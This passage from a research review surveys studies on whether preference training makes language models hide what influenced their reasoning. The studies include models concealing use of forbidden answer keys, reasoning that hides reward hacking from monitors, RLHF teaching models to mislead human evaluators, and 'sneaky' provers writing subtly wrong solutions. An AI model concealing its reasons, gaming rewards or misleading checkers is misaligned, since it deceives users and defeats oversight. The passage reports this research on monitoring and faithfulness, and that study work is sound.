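| BiasQA: admits relying on a stereotype | 23.3 | 30.3 |

The Math Book figures are weaker evidence than they look. Selection raised accuracy by 18.4 points with the solution in the prompt and by 22.2 points without it, so most of the improvement probably came from picking better answers. Reliance on the solution, measured by the accuracy it added, fell from 18.8 to 15.0 points, perhaps because accuracy had little room left to rise. The share of responses that mentioned the solution fell by about as much as it varies between repeated runs. Still, the solution added 15 points of accuracy after selection, while fewer than 2 per cent of the selected responses mentioned it.

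BiasQA gives a clearer result. Reliance on the profession rose from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose by only 7. The true number of admissions may be lower, because the model used to count them tended to count admissions that weren't there. Its labels matched the researchers' only 79 per cent of the time on this task, compared with 95 per cent on Math Book.

For DPO, the researchers sampled ten responses to each training prompt and used the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the preferred and rejected responses. They made eight comparisons, covering both tasks, both reward models and two ways of choosing the model's answer (the most likely response, or the majority of 16 samples). In seven of the eight, reliance grew and admissions did not grow as much. With the larger reward model, for example, reliance on the solutions in the most likely response rose from 18.1 to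 23.9 points, while admissions rose by less, from 1.6 to 4.3 per cent.

Ferreira and colleagues used a stricter measure for individual responses, calling a response unfaithful if it gave the cued answer, didn't mention using the cue, and changed when they removed the cue. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful answers by majority vote. The last column shows the effect of their remedy.

| Task and reward model | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with the remedy |
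|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, 8 billion | 27.2 | 34.0 | 31.6 |
| Math Book, 27 billion | 27.2 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
| BiasQA, 8 billion | 14.1 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| BiasQA, 27 billion | 14.1 | 25.0 | 11.7 |

On BiasQA, DPO with the larger reward model made unfaithful answers much more common, while DPO with the smaller one made them rarer. The prompts and the algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from how the two reward models ranked the responses. Both changes were smaller, but in the same directions, when measured on the most likely response instead of the majority vote.

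### Telling the reward model about the cue

The remedy is to show the reward model when the cue appears to have changed the answer. For each response, the researchers also sample an answer to the prompt without the cue. If the two answers differ in the relevant way, the researchers add a sentence to the response before scoring it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model can then penalize the response for breaking the rule, whether or not the original response mentioned using the cue.

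The experiment tested two triggers for adding the sentence. The simpler one adds it whenever the answer changes, which requires no knowledge of the right answer. But a model's answer can change by chance, so this trigger sometimes flags a response that didn't use the cue. The narrower trigger adds the sentence only if the original answer matches the cue and the new one doesn't. In best-of-16 selection with the larger reward model, the narrower trigger removed 41 per cent of the remaining reliance on the cue in Math Book and 71 per cent in BiasQA, compared with 9 and 32 per cent for the simpler one. Adding the sentence to every response did little, so the benefit came from the information about which responses to flag, not from the wording.

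With DPO, the remedy reduced unfaithful answers in 14 of 16 comparisons. The two exceptions were on Math Book, with the simpler trigger and the larger reward model. Even with the narrower trigger, Math Book's majority answers were less faithful after DPO than before.

The remedy did more to discourage use of the cue than to encourage admissions. In best-of-16 selection with the narrower trigger, admissions stayed at about 2 per cent on Math Book and 30 per cent on BiasQA. This makes sense because the added sentence exposes candid and concealing responses alike, which removes the advantage of concealment without rewarding candour. DPO on BiasQA was a partial exception, with admissions in majority answers rising from 7.2 to 19.0 per cent under the larger reward model and the simpler trigger.

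### How far the result reaches

Ferreira and colleagues tested only two small chat models. The second, Llama-3.2-3B, gave similar results. Selecting the best of 16 responses raised its accuracy on Math Book from 52.6 to 90.3 per cent, while its rate of admissions went from 3.0 to 2.2 per cent.

The researchers also built the conflict into the prompt. Most users don't paste in an answer key and then forbid the model to read it, though some real requests have this form, as when an employer uploads job applications and asks the model to ignore the applicants' ages. Because the researchers trained and tested on prompts of the same kind, their figures estimate the effect where such conflicts are common in the training data. The incentive to conceal a forbidden cue would arise less often in a mixture of ordinary requests, where few responses involve one.

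The researchers didn't run DPO on the same prompts without the instruction, which would be a useful comparison. The reward model's scores suggest that this training would not favor hiding the solutions. If the model's admissions still didn't increase as much as its reliance on the solutions, the cause would have to be something other than the penalty for breaking the rule.

The remedy also depends on knowing which cue to remove. Deleting a solution from a booklet is easy, but removing hints of an applicant's age from an application is harder because they may be spread over dates, job titles and schools. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using one language model to find such details and another to rewrite them, but haven't tested this. In a preliminary test on multiple-choice questions about software, models trained with the narrower trigger relied less on the solutions in three of four comparisons,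 but how often they admitted relying on them hardly changed.

### Rewarding only the final output

In these experiments, the reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. Many current models write their reasoning separately, so developers can leave it unscored in the hope of keeping it faithful. But scoring only the output may still change the reasoning.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways that training on a model's output could also change its reasoning. First, the same network writes both, so a habit it learns for the output may carry over to the reasoning. Second, the output follows from the reasoning, so if candid reasoning tends to lead to a candid answer, penalising that answer also makes candid reasoning less likely.

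The formula for the optimum of RLHF gives an idea of the size of the second effect. Suppose a model's hidden reasoning mentions the booklet half the time. When it does, the answer mentions it 60 per cent of the time; otherwise the answer never does. If raters take one point off answers that mention the booklet, and β = 1, the new share of reasoning that mentions it is

0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × e⁻¹) / [0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × e⁻¹) + 0.5] ≈ 0.38.

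At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, the share falls to about 0.32. Nobody has scored the reasoning in either case. If the candour of the answer didn't depend on the candour of the reasoning, this route would have no effect and the share would stay at one half.

A model's reasoning can also fail to reveal what training rewards even if nobody penalises an admission. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on rewards that contradicted the task and depended only on the output. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only responses that exceeded it earned a reward. In another, the model compared two responses that people had rated equally, and was rewarded for favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In a coding task, programs earned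 a reward for passing some of the tests but not all. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on a reward that matched the task.

After training on the flawed rewards, the models broke the stated rules in 87 per cent of responses on average, compared with 5 per cent for the copies. A monitor that read the reasoning caught only 18 per cent of the violations. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, but answers could be up to three times the permitted length. When comparing responses, the models rarely mentioned which company's model had written them. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code".

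Yan and Hewitt think this happens because models reason about what is in the prompt, while training pushes the output towards whatever earns the reward. Monitorability mostly stayed low while violations became more common, rather than degrading as their title says. The reasoning may never have described the new behaviour, so it needn't have become more deceptive. The coding runs in which monitorability collapsed are better evidence of an actual loss.

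The average monitorability score was also low when the reward didn't contradict the prompt. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt but kept rewarding long answers, the score was 0.19 on g-mean², compared with 0.21 before. Reasoning from the original word-limit runs could also lead an untrained copy of the model to write overlong answers. That reasoning contained long lists of topics to cover, which affected the length, but no statement that length was the aim.

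A program calculated these rewards, so this isn't a test of preference optimisation. But people and reward models often favour longer answers, and the result suggests that a model could learn to satisfy such a bias without mentioning it in its reasoning. This loss of faithfulness would have a different cause from the one in the Math Book experiment. It could happen without raters objecting to admissions, if they rewarded something that the model had no reason to write about.

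Training models to answer correctly has had mixed effects on their stated reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that it can make reasoning easier to monitor, especially early in training, but only with suitable data, where varied tasks and instruction-following examples mattered. Better reasoning performance didn't reliably bring more transparency. They attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers depending more on the reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that rewarding accuracy alone generally made their reasoning less faithful, according to a judge model. Training without preference optimisation can therefore also lower faithfulness.

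### Rewarding accurate disclosure

Several groups have tried to train models directly to disclose their reasons. Yan and Hewitt's method first identifies what the reward favours. After a first training run, another language model reads sample outputs with their scores and proposes descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the description that most helps an untrained model score well. They then repeat the training, adding the description to the prompt for half the samples. The model learns from all the samples as if it had seen only the ordinary prompt, so it learns to discuss the reward even when the prompt doesn't describe it.

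The monitor then caught 85 per cent of violations instead of 18. The reasoning included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still broke the rules in 79 per cent of responses, so the method mostly made bad behaviour visible without removing it. It also increased false alarms, especially when the task was to compare two responses. In that task, the monitor flagged correctly trained models for describing their own legitimate reward.

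*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* rewards a closer match between influence and disclosure. The researchers insert a word or a hint into a question and see whether the model's answer changes. The model's explanation earns

reward = 1 if it mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer,
or if it doesn't mention the insertion and the insertion had no effect; otherwise 0.

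The researchers measure success by the correlation between whether an insertion had an effect and whether the model mentions it. A model can't do well by mentioning every insertion, because half the examples contain insertions that had no effect. If a model mentions 75 per cent of the insertions that mattered and 25 per cent of those that didn't, the correlation is 0.5. Training on inserted words raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B, and the gains carried over to other sets of questions.

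They carried over much less well to other kinds of influence. The Llama model trained on inserted words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints about what the user or a teacher believed. Training on those hints didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. The training would probably have transferred better if the models had learned a general habit of reporting what influenced them.

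Another problem is that the scores rely on a record, made before training and not updated, of which insertions changed the model's answers. The answers may have shifted during training to fit that record, which would raise the scores without any improvement in disclosure.

Supervised training had taught the same models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, but they still tended to leave the insertion out of their explanations. So a model can have the information needed for a faithful explanation and not use it, which suggests that at least some of the loss of faithfulness comes from what the model has learned to report.

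Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained on a wider range of influences: extra evidence, suggested answers, pressure to perform badly on a test, and incentives to deceive. They used three methods. In two, a copy of the model with additional guidance showed the trained model how to describe an influence. The third was reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| | Reasoning says the model is following the influence | Reasoning doesn't say so |
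|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the influence | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't follow it | −2 | 0 |

The researchers tested three models with three monitors on 12 tasks kept out of the training data. Average monitorability rose in all 27 combinations of model, monitor and training method. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points out of 100, but scores on some tasks fell considerably.

They also used a stricter score. The usual score, like the one in *Monitoring Monitorability*, assumes that the monitor's flags fall on answers the influence caused. In the earlier example, a hint caused at least 71 per cent of the hinted answers and the monitor flagged 60 per cent of all hinted answers, so the true positive rate was 0.60/0.71, or 0.85. But the model might have given some of the flagged answers without the hint. The stricter score assumes the worst case, in which the monitor flagged every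 answer the model would have given anyway. The true positive rate is then (0.60 + 0.71 − 1)/0.71, or about 0.43. Monitorability still rose in 26 of the 27 combinations by this score.

Fu and colleagues say that their results don't establish greater faithfulness. Used alone, the reward would also favor misconduct that the model is open about over good conduct. When someone pressures the model to deceive a customer, it earns 4 points for openly going along and nothing for ignoring the pressure.

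### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

Other methods reward reasoning for its connection to the answer, without telling the model which influences to mention. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with DPO in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one measure of faithfulness, and used the highest-scoring ones as preferred responses and the lowest-scoring ones as rejected responses. They also tried supervised training on the highest-scoring ones.

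Both kinds of training generally raised the chosen measure in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the measures were how far the model's confidence in its answer dropped when the researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake or replaced the text with dots. A fourth was whether the answer stayed the same when they paraphrased the reasoning, and a fifth was whether the answer changed after they made the model forget the knowledge behind individual steps.

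Training on one way of altering the text improved the results for another in only 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, compared with about 36 in each set by chance. Training on the forgetting measure transferred more reliably, improving the other measures in 47 of 55 cases. However, on the science questions, training directly on the forgetting measure raised its score by only about 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues left out cue tests, so their results don't show whether the models became more likely to admit using a forbidden solution.

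*Why2Speak* (2026) similarly rewarded a model for making its decisions depend on its reasoning, but the trained model was no more faithful than the starting model or one trained on accuracy alone. The likely reason is that removing the reasoning also changes the format of the text. A model can therefore earn the reward if its decisions depend on having some text in the reasoning section, whatever the content. To rule this out, developers would have to compare the real reasoning with filler text in the same format.

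Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that helps to predict the output. They sample several responses to a prompt and check how probable each output is after its own reasoning compared with the reasoning from all the samples:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(output | own reasoning) − log(average P(output | each sampled reasoning))],

where L is the length of the output in tokens and every probability is also conditional on the prompt. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer has probability 0.8 whatever the reasoning says, the reward is zero.

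A model could exploit this by inventing a private code that predicts its outputs but means nothing to a reader. The researchers therefore penalise changes in the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. They also focus training on the least informative samples.

The method reduced cheating in a small coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and hide it from a monitor. Cheating fell from 86 to 27 per cent of responses, and correct solutions rose from 11 to 49 per cent. The monitor caught 37 per cent of the remaining cheating, up from 1 per cent, with few extra false alarms. Rewarding the model for longer reasoning instead, until its reasoning reached about the same average length, raised the catch rate only to 4 per cent. The method also worked on a customer-support model that had learned from documents to deny product defects. Denials fell from 56 to 24 per cent, and the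 monitor caught 93 per cent of the remaining denials, up from 39 per cent.

The method doesn't require telling the model what a monitor is looking for, which is an advantage over training on a fixed list of cues. But predicting an output is different from explaining it. If a student's model would give the same derivation whether or not its hidden reasoning mentioned the booklet, mentioning the booklet wouldn't be rewarded. Fu and colleagues similarly argue that this kind of objective can reward information unrelated to what the monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues found that on safety benchmarks, unsafe responses became easier to predict, but the reasoning's measured influence on the answer didn't increase.

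### Is the loss inherent in preference training?

These experiments suggest that preference optimisation need not make models less faithful. Ferreira and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both used DPO on ranked responses from small chat models. DPO tended to increase undisclosed reliance on an influence when the ranking came from a reward model that had no information about that influence, and it generally raised a measure of faithfulness when responses were ranked by that measure. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* also cites a 2025 finding by McMillan and others that ordinary RLHF can improve faithfulness in some settings.

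Ordinary ratings can't reward a true account of a model's reasons over an equally convincing false one. The successful methods all add something that ratings lack, such as a second answer given without the cue, a description of the reward, or a measure of how the reasoning affects the output. If developers rely on ratings alone, a loss of faithfulness could be a regular side effect of preference training, even though the algorithm doesn't require it.

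Because the training transfers weakly, a developer can't assume that a model trained to disclose suggested answers will also disclose that it favoured an applicant because of age. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that a later round of preference optimisation without such checks could undo earlier gains in faithfulness. Anwar and colleagues have not yet established how well their gains survive further training.

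## Experiments on whether people can check the answers

Readers may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is right even when the model is candid about its reasoning. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write in more and less assertive styles, and found that an assertive style skewed how many factual errors annotators noticed. They also reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

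If raters overlook errors in confident prose, training on their ratings could teach a model to write wrong answers that people accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this idea. Its results look alarming, but later work found serious faults in part of the experiment.

### Wrong answers that people accept

The experiment had a reading task and a programming task. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection based on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. For the programming task, the model had to write Python programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

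Wen and colleagues used PPO to further train two 7-billion-parameter models that had already gone through supervised training on the tasks. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on 8,525 human judgments of arguments about questions like those in the task and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies.

The researchers didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the problem's two easiest tests. This imitates how people check programs: in a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts (correlation 0.59) nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63).

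The researchers then hired people to judge the models' outputs. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments, and none of them knew whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

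After RLHF, the models were barely better or no better at either task, but people approved their outputs more often. The table gives percentages before and after RLHF, except for approval, where it gives the change in percentage points.

| | Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
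| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than tossing a coin, though the scoring inflates it slightly. An answer of "unsure" counted as rejecting the output, which was an error whenever the output was correct. This doesn't inflate the false acceptance rates. The researchers also calculated those rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

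Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people did not drive the result.

The outputs suggest how the models misled people. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model's arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Its arguments were more consistent after RLHF. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

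After RLHF, the model's programs avoided the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One incorrect program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but it often failed the evaluator's first test, and its error was easy to locate.

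Wen's team also trained models with rewards for right answers and for programs that passed every test. These models improved at the tasks, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than it had with the other rewards. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, because the reward didn't depend on them, and people often answered "unsure". So the harm in the main experiment came from the imperfect rewards, not from reinforcement learning in general.

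### Faults in the reading experiment

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had set out to build on this work, published a critical re-examination of it, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they object that the experiment gave the models very little chance to do anything but mislead.

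The first problem was that the training code cut each story given to the model to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it classified 86 to 88 per cent of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question.

The second problem was that the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. Without the story, they couldn't distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones, so they could score an argument on little except how persuasive it sounded.

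Together these faults removed most of the reward for being right. The model usually couldn't find the answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When Chandna's team repeated the training with the original code, the model learned to give the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. The letter was sometimes A and sometimes B. With two options, that strategy is right about half the time, which would explain why accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. The model still improved its arguments, which could earn it more reward.

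They then fixed the set-up for the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with reward, from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

To separate the causes, they kept the newer model and the added reasoning but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model without a story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full story. But the original pattern, in which accuracy fell as reward rose, didn't return, which doesn't fit well with their statement that the faults alone caused it. The older model or the lack of prior reasoning must have contributed too, but they didn't test these two changes separately.

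Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately shortened the texts and limited the information to make the design realistic, and that human judges in an earlier study hadn't had the whole story either. In a written reply, they added that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, and that popular training software often truncates texts. They conceded that the largest AI companies might be able to afford training on long texts, but said many others might not. They still describe the result as unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as deception.

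The point about time is partly convincing, since a passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, too many to read carefully in three minutes. But the evaluators could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do because it wasn't given the story. Chandna's team points out that the judges in the earlier study also had other aids for checking an argument. The reward model therefore had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The original paper's main text doesn't mention this, but the story is missing from the list of the reward model's inputs in an appendix.

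### What survives

The re-examination doesn't dispute the human measurements. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these models after training, even though they had the passage and the reward model didn't. This is the most informative result of the reading experiment, because it shows that arguments a model learned in order to satisfy a reward model that couldn't see the passage can also mislead people who have the passage but no time to read it all. A developer could create similar conditions by training a lease-summarising model with a reward model that never sees the leases.

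The size of the effect is much less useful. The false acceptance rate rose by 24 points in models that mostly couldn't find the answer and were trained with a reward that couldn't detect it, so the figure isn't an estimate of what RLHF does when the model and the rater can both read the document.

Nobody knows what that estimate would be, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people. They showed that accuracy improves, but a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to spot. Suppose the false acceptance rate in their repaired experiment had still risen from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as it did in the original. People would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training (51 wrong answers × 0.467) and about 20 afterwards (28 × 0.702). They would have accepted fewer wrong answers overall, but would have been more likely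 to accept any given wrong answer. Only a new human study could show whether this happens.

They also didn't rerun the version with the other reading reward, though its reward model had the same blind spot. They examined the programming task only in part, and found that the code truncated roughly 30 per cent of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens and limited the model's programs to the same length. That limit could have led the model to write dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability without any influence from evaluators' habits.

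Still, most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running real tests, so a model could earn it by writing a correct program. This makes the programming result the stronger of the two. A model trained to pass two easy tests learned to write programs that also passed the three to five tests evaluators wrote, but its programs weren't correct more often. A program calculated the reward, so this isn't strictly a result about preference optimisation, but training on human approval could have the same effect if evaluators check programs with a few tests of their own.

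The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically, using a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen's model. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made hard to see.

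### Training only for correct answers

Rewards other than human approval can also make answers harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for the correct final answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were mostly unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

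In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions under the 45-second limit. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions and collected 15,983 judgments, after excluding four people who did no better than chance. The contractors could reliably judge solutions from before the training. They became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, and the loss was greatest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most need to be able to check the answer.

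No one's preferences entered this reward, so the harm came from outcome-based reinforcement learning, not from preference optimisation.

This is compatible with Wen's comparison, even though training on correctness misled people much less there than the other rewards did. In both experiments, the reward for correctness ignored the quality of the explanation, and the explanation helped little. Wen's evaluators could say they were unsure, and often did, which kept them from accepting wrong answers. Training a model on correctness tends to leave people without a good way to check its answers, while training it to persuade an uninformed judge can make them confident in wrong ones.

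### Helpful and sneaky solutions

The OpenAI group trained the model against a much smaller one to restore legibility. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Depending on its prompt, the prover plays either a helpful role, in which it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or a sneaky role, in which it tries to get incorrect ones accepted.

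Training alternates between the two models:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it gives the correct ones higher scores. This resembles fitting a reward model, but with the known answers in place of people's preferences.
2. They train the prover with reinforcement learning against the new verifier, assigning it a role at random for each problem.
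3. They add the prover's latest solutions to the verifier's training data, then start again with fresh copies of both models.

Each new verifier therefore trains on the tricks that fooled earlier ones. The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V′ is the score minus that average, then

- reward = V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky)
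- reward = −V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
- reward = −1 if V′ is zero or below.

Suppose four attempts score 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 1, so the values of V′ are 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, the helpful prover gets 2 for the first and −1 for each of the others. A sneaky prover would get −2 for the first and 1 for the second for the same solutions. A correct solution that the verifier scores below average gets −1 in either role, so the helpful prover's solutions have to be both correct and clear.

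The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first and used the verifier's score only to rank solutions that suited the role. This worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise a sneaky solution without finding the mistake in it.

With the first reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, and each gallon covers 400. The solution adds the areas correctly but gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. It then works out the cost without another mistake. A person with 45 seconds to check the solution could easily miss the division error.

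The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. The researchers couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check anything, while one very similar to the prover is easier for the prover to outguess in its sneaky role.

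### The human results and the legibility tax

Although only small models had judged the solutions during training, people benefited too. Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as they had been before training, and many more of them were correct.

However, fewer answers were correct than after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent, according to a later paper on the method. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much harm results from accepting a wrong answer. To illustrate with invented acceptance rates, suppose a person checks 100 answers from each model. With the more accurate model, the person accepts 85 per cent of the 80 correct answers and half of the 20 wrong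 ones, which makes 68 correct and 10 wrong. With the more legible model, the person accepts 90 per cent of the 60 correct answers and 15 per cent of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 54 correct and 6 wrong. The person using the more legible model therefore accepts 14 fewer correct answers, but also 4 fewer wrong ones.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. In an earlier pilot, people's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, as one would expect if the errors were becoming subtler. But the pilot had only ten contractors, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

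The same pilot included the group's closest approximation to preference optimisation. The prover had no roles, and its only reward was the verifier's score, much as a chat model's only reward in RLHF is the reward model's score. Within each round the prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier, and accuracy collapsed. Retraining the verifier on the resulting solutions generally made it harder to exploit in the next round, but people became no better at judging the solutions. Given the pilot's flaws, this isn't strong evidence that rewarding persuasion alone fails to improve legibility. But the evidence of a benefit for people comes only from the version in which correctness counted and an adversary kept testing the verifier.

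All of this depended on problems with known answers, since the verifier's training and the roles both require knowing which solutions are correct. The group tested only one set of fairly easy mathematics problems. To train on a question such as whether a tenant can leave a lease early, a developer would first need a reliable answer, and there may be none. The researchers hope that habits learned on problems with known answers will carry over to others, but they haven't tested this.

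### Writing the explanation separately

A model that has to find the answer and explain it in the same text may have to compromise on both. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a clear solution. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with small open models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness, then a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them.

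The translator must keep the solver's final answer, even if it is wrong. If the answer is right, the translator gets a higher reward for a more convincing solution. It loses reward if the answer is wrong and the solution convinces the verifier more than average. The game keeps the original's sneaky role, but here that role is given the true answer so that it can avoid it.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was correct 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent, so the tax almost disappeared. In Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game, the prover was correct only 22.3 per cent of the time. That comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

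They also didn't test the solutions on people. The translations became shorter and better organised over the rounds, but that is evidence only of readability. We know that the method preserves accuracy, but we won't know whether it preserves the gain in legibility until someone repeats the 45-second test with these solutions.

Even if it does, the method can produce a legible translation that isn't faithful to the solver's reasoning. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, which happened 99.8 per cent of the time. This doesn't measure whether the steps match the solver's own. If the solver had copied the answer from the student's booklet, a good translator would produce a clean derivation that didn't mention the booklet, even if the solver's original had.

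### Explanations people like and explanations that help them

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested what happens to people's judgment when a model trains on real preferences between explanations, which neither prover-verifier games nor the repaired reading experiment shows. Participants read a short social media post and decided whether a person or an AI had written it. The post came with a few hints, such as "Look for informal emotive language", but no verdict.

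The researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of hints from 1,819 people, fitted a reward model to them, and used it to train a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. In 550 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's hints to those of commercial models without this training 62.2 per cent of the time.

For a second version, the researchers rewarded hints that led people to the right decision. They first recorded 21,263 decisions by 2,452 people and trained a simulator to predict what someone would decide after reading a given post and hints. The reward was

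reward = log q,

where q is the simulator's probability that a person would decide correctly. There were also small penalties for length and for drifting from the starting model. If better hints raise q from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward rises from about −0.69 to about −0.22.

They then compared the versions in a randomised experiment with 1,277 people, who made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct decisions, adjusted for differences between participants and posts. It leaves out a group whose hints came from an untrained model with worked examples in its prompt.

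| Source of the hints | Participants | All posts | AI-written posts | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 81 | 50.2 | 45.4 | 55.0 |
| Untrained model | 60 | 51.2 | 42.4 | 59.9 |
| Model trained on people's preferences | 97 | 54.0 | 44.9 | 62.9 |
| Model trained to classify posts correctly itself | 326 | 54.7 | 48.2 | 61.1 |
| Model trained on decisions simulated by a language model | 350 | 55.2 | 48.3 | 61.9 |
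| Model trained on people's decisions | 325 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 66.7 |

Training on preferences produced hints that people liked but that hardly helped them. These hints were still 2.8 points better than the untrained model's, though with groups this small the difference could be chance. The experiment is therefore evidence that preference is a poor guide to usefulness, but it doesn't show that optimising for preference makes hints less useful. The groups also weren't all on the website at the same time, so differences in who visited may have affected the comparison.

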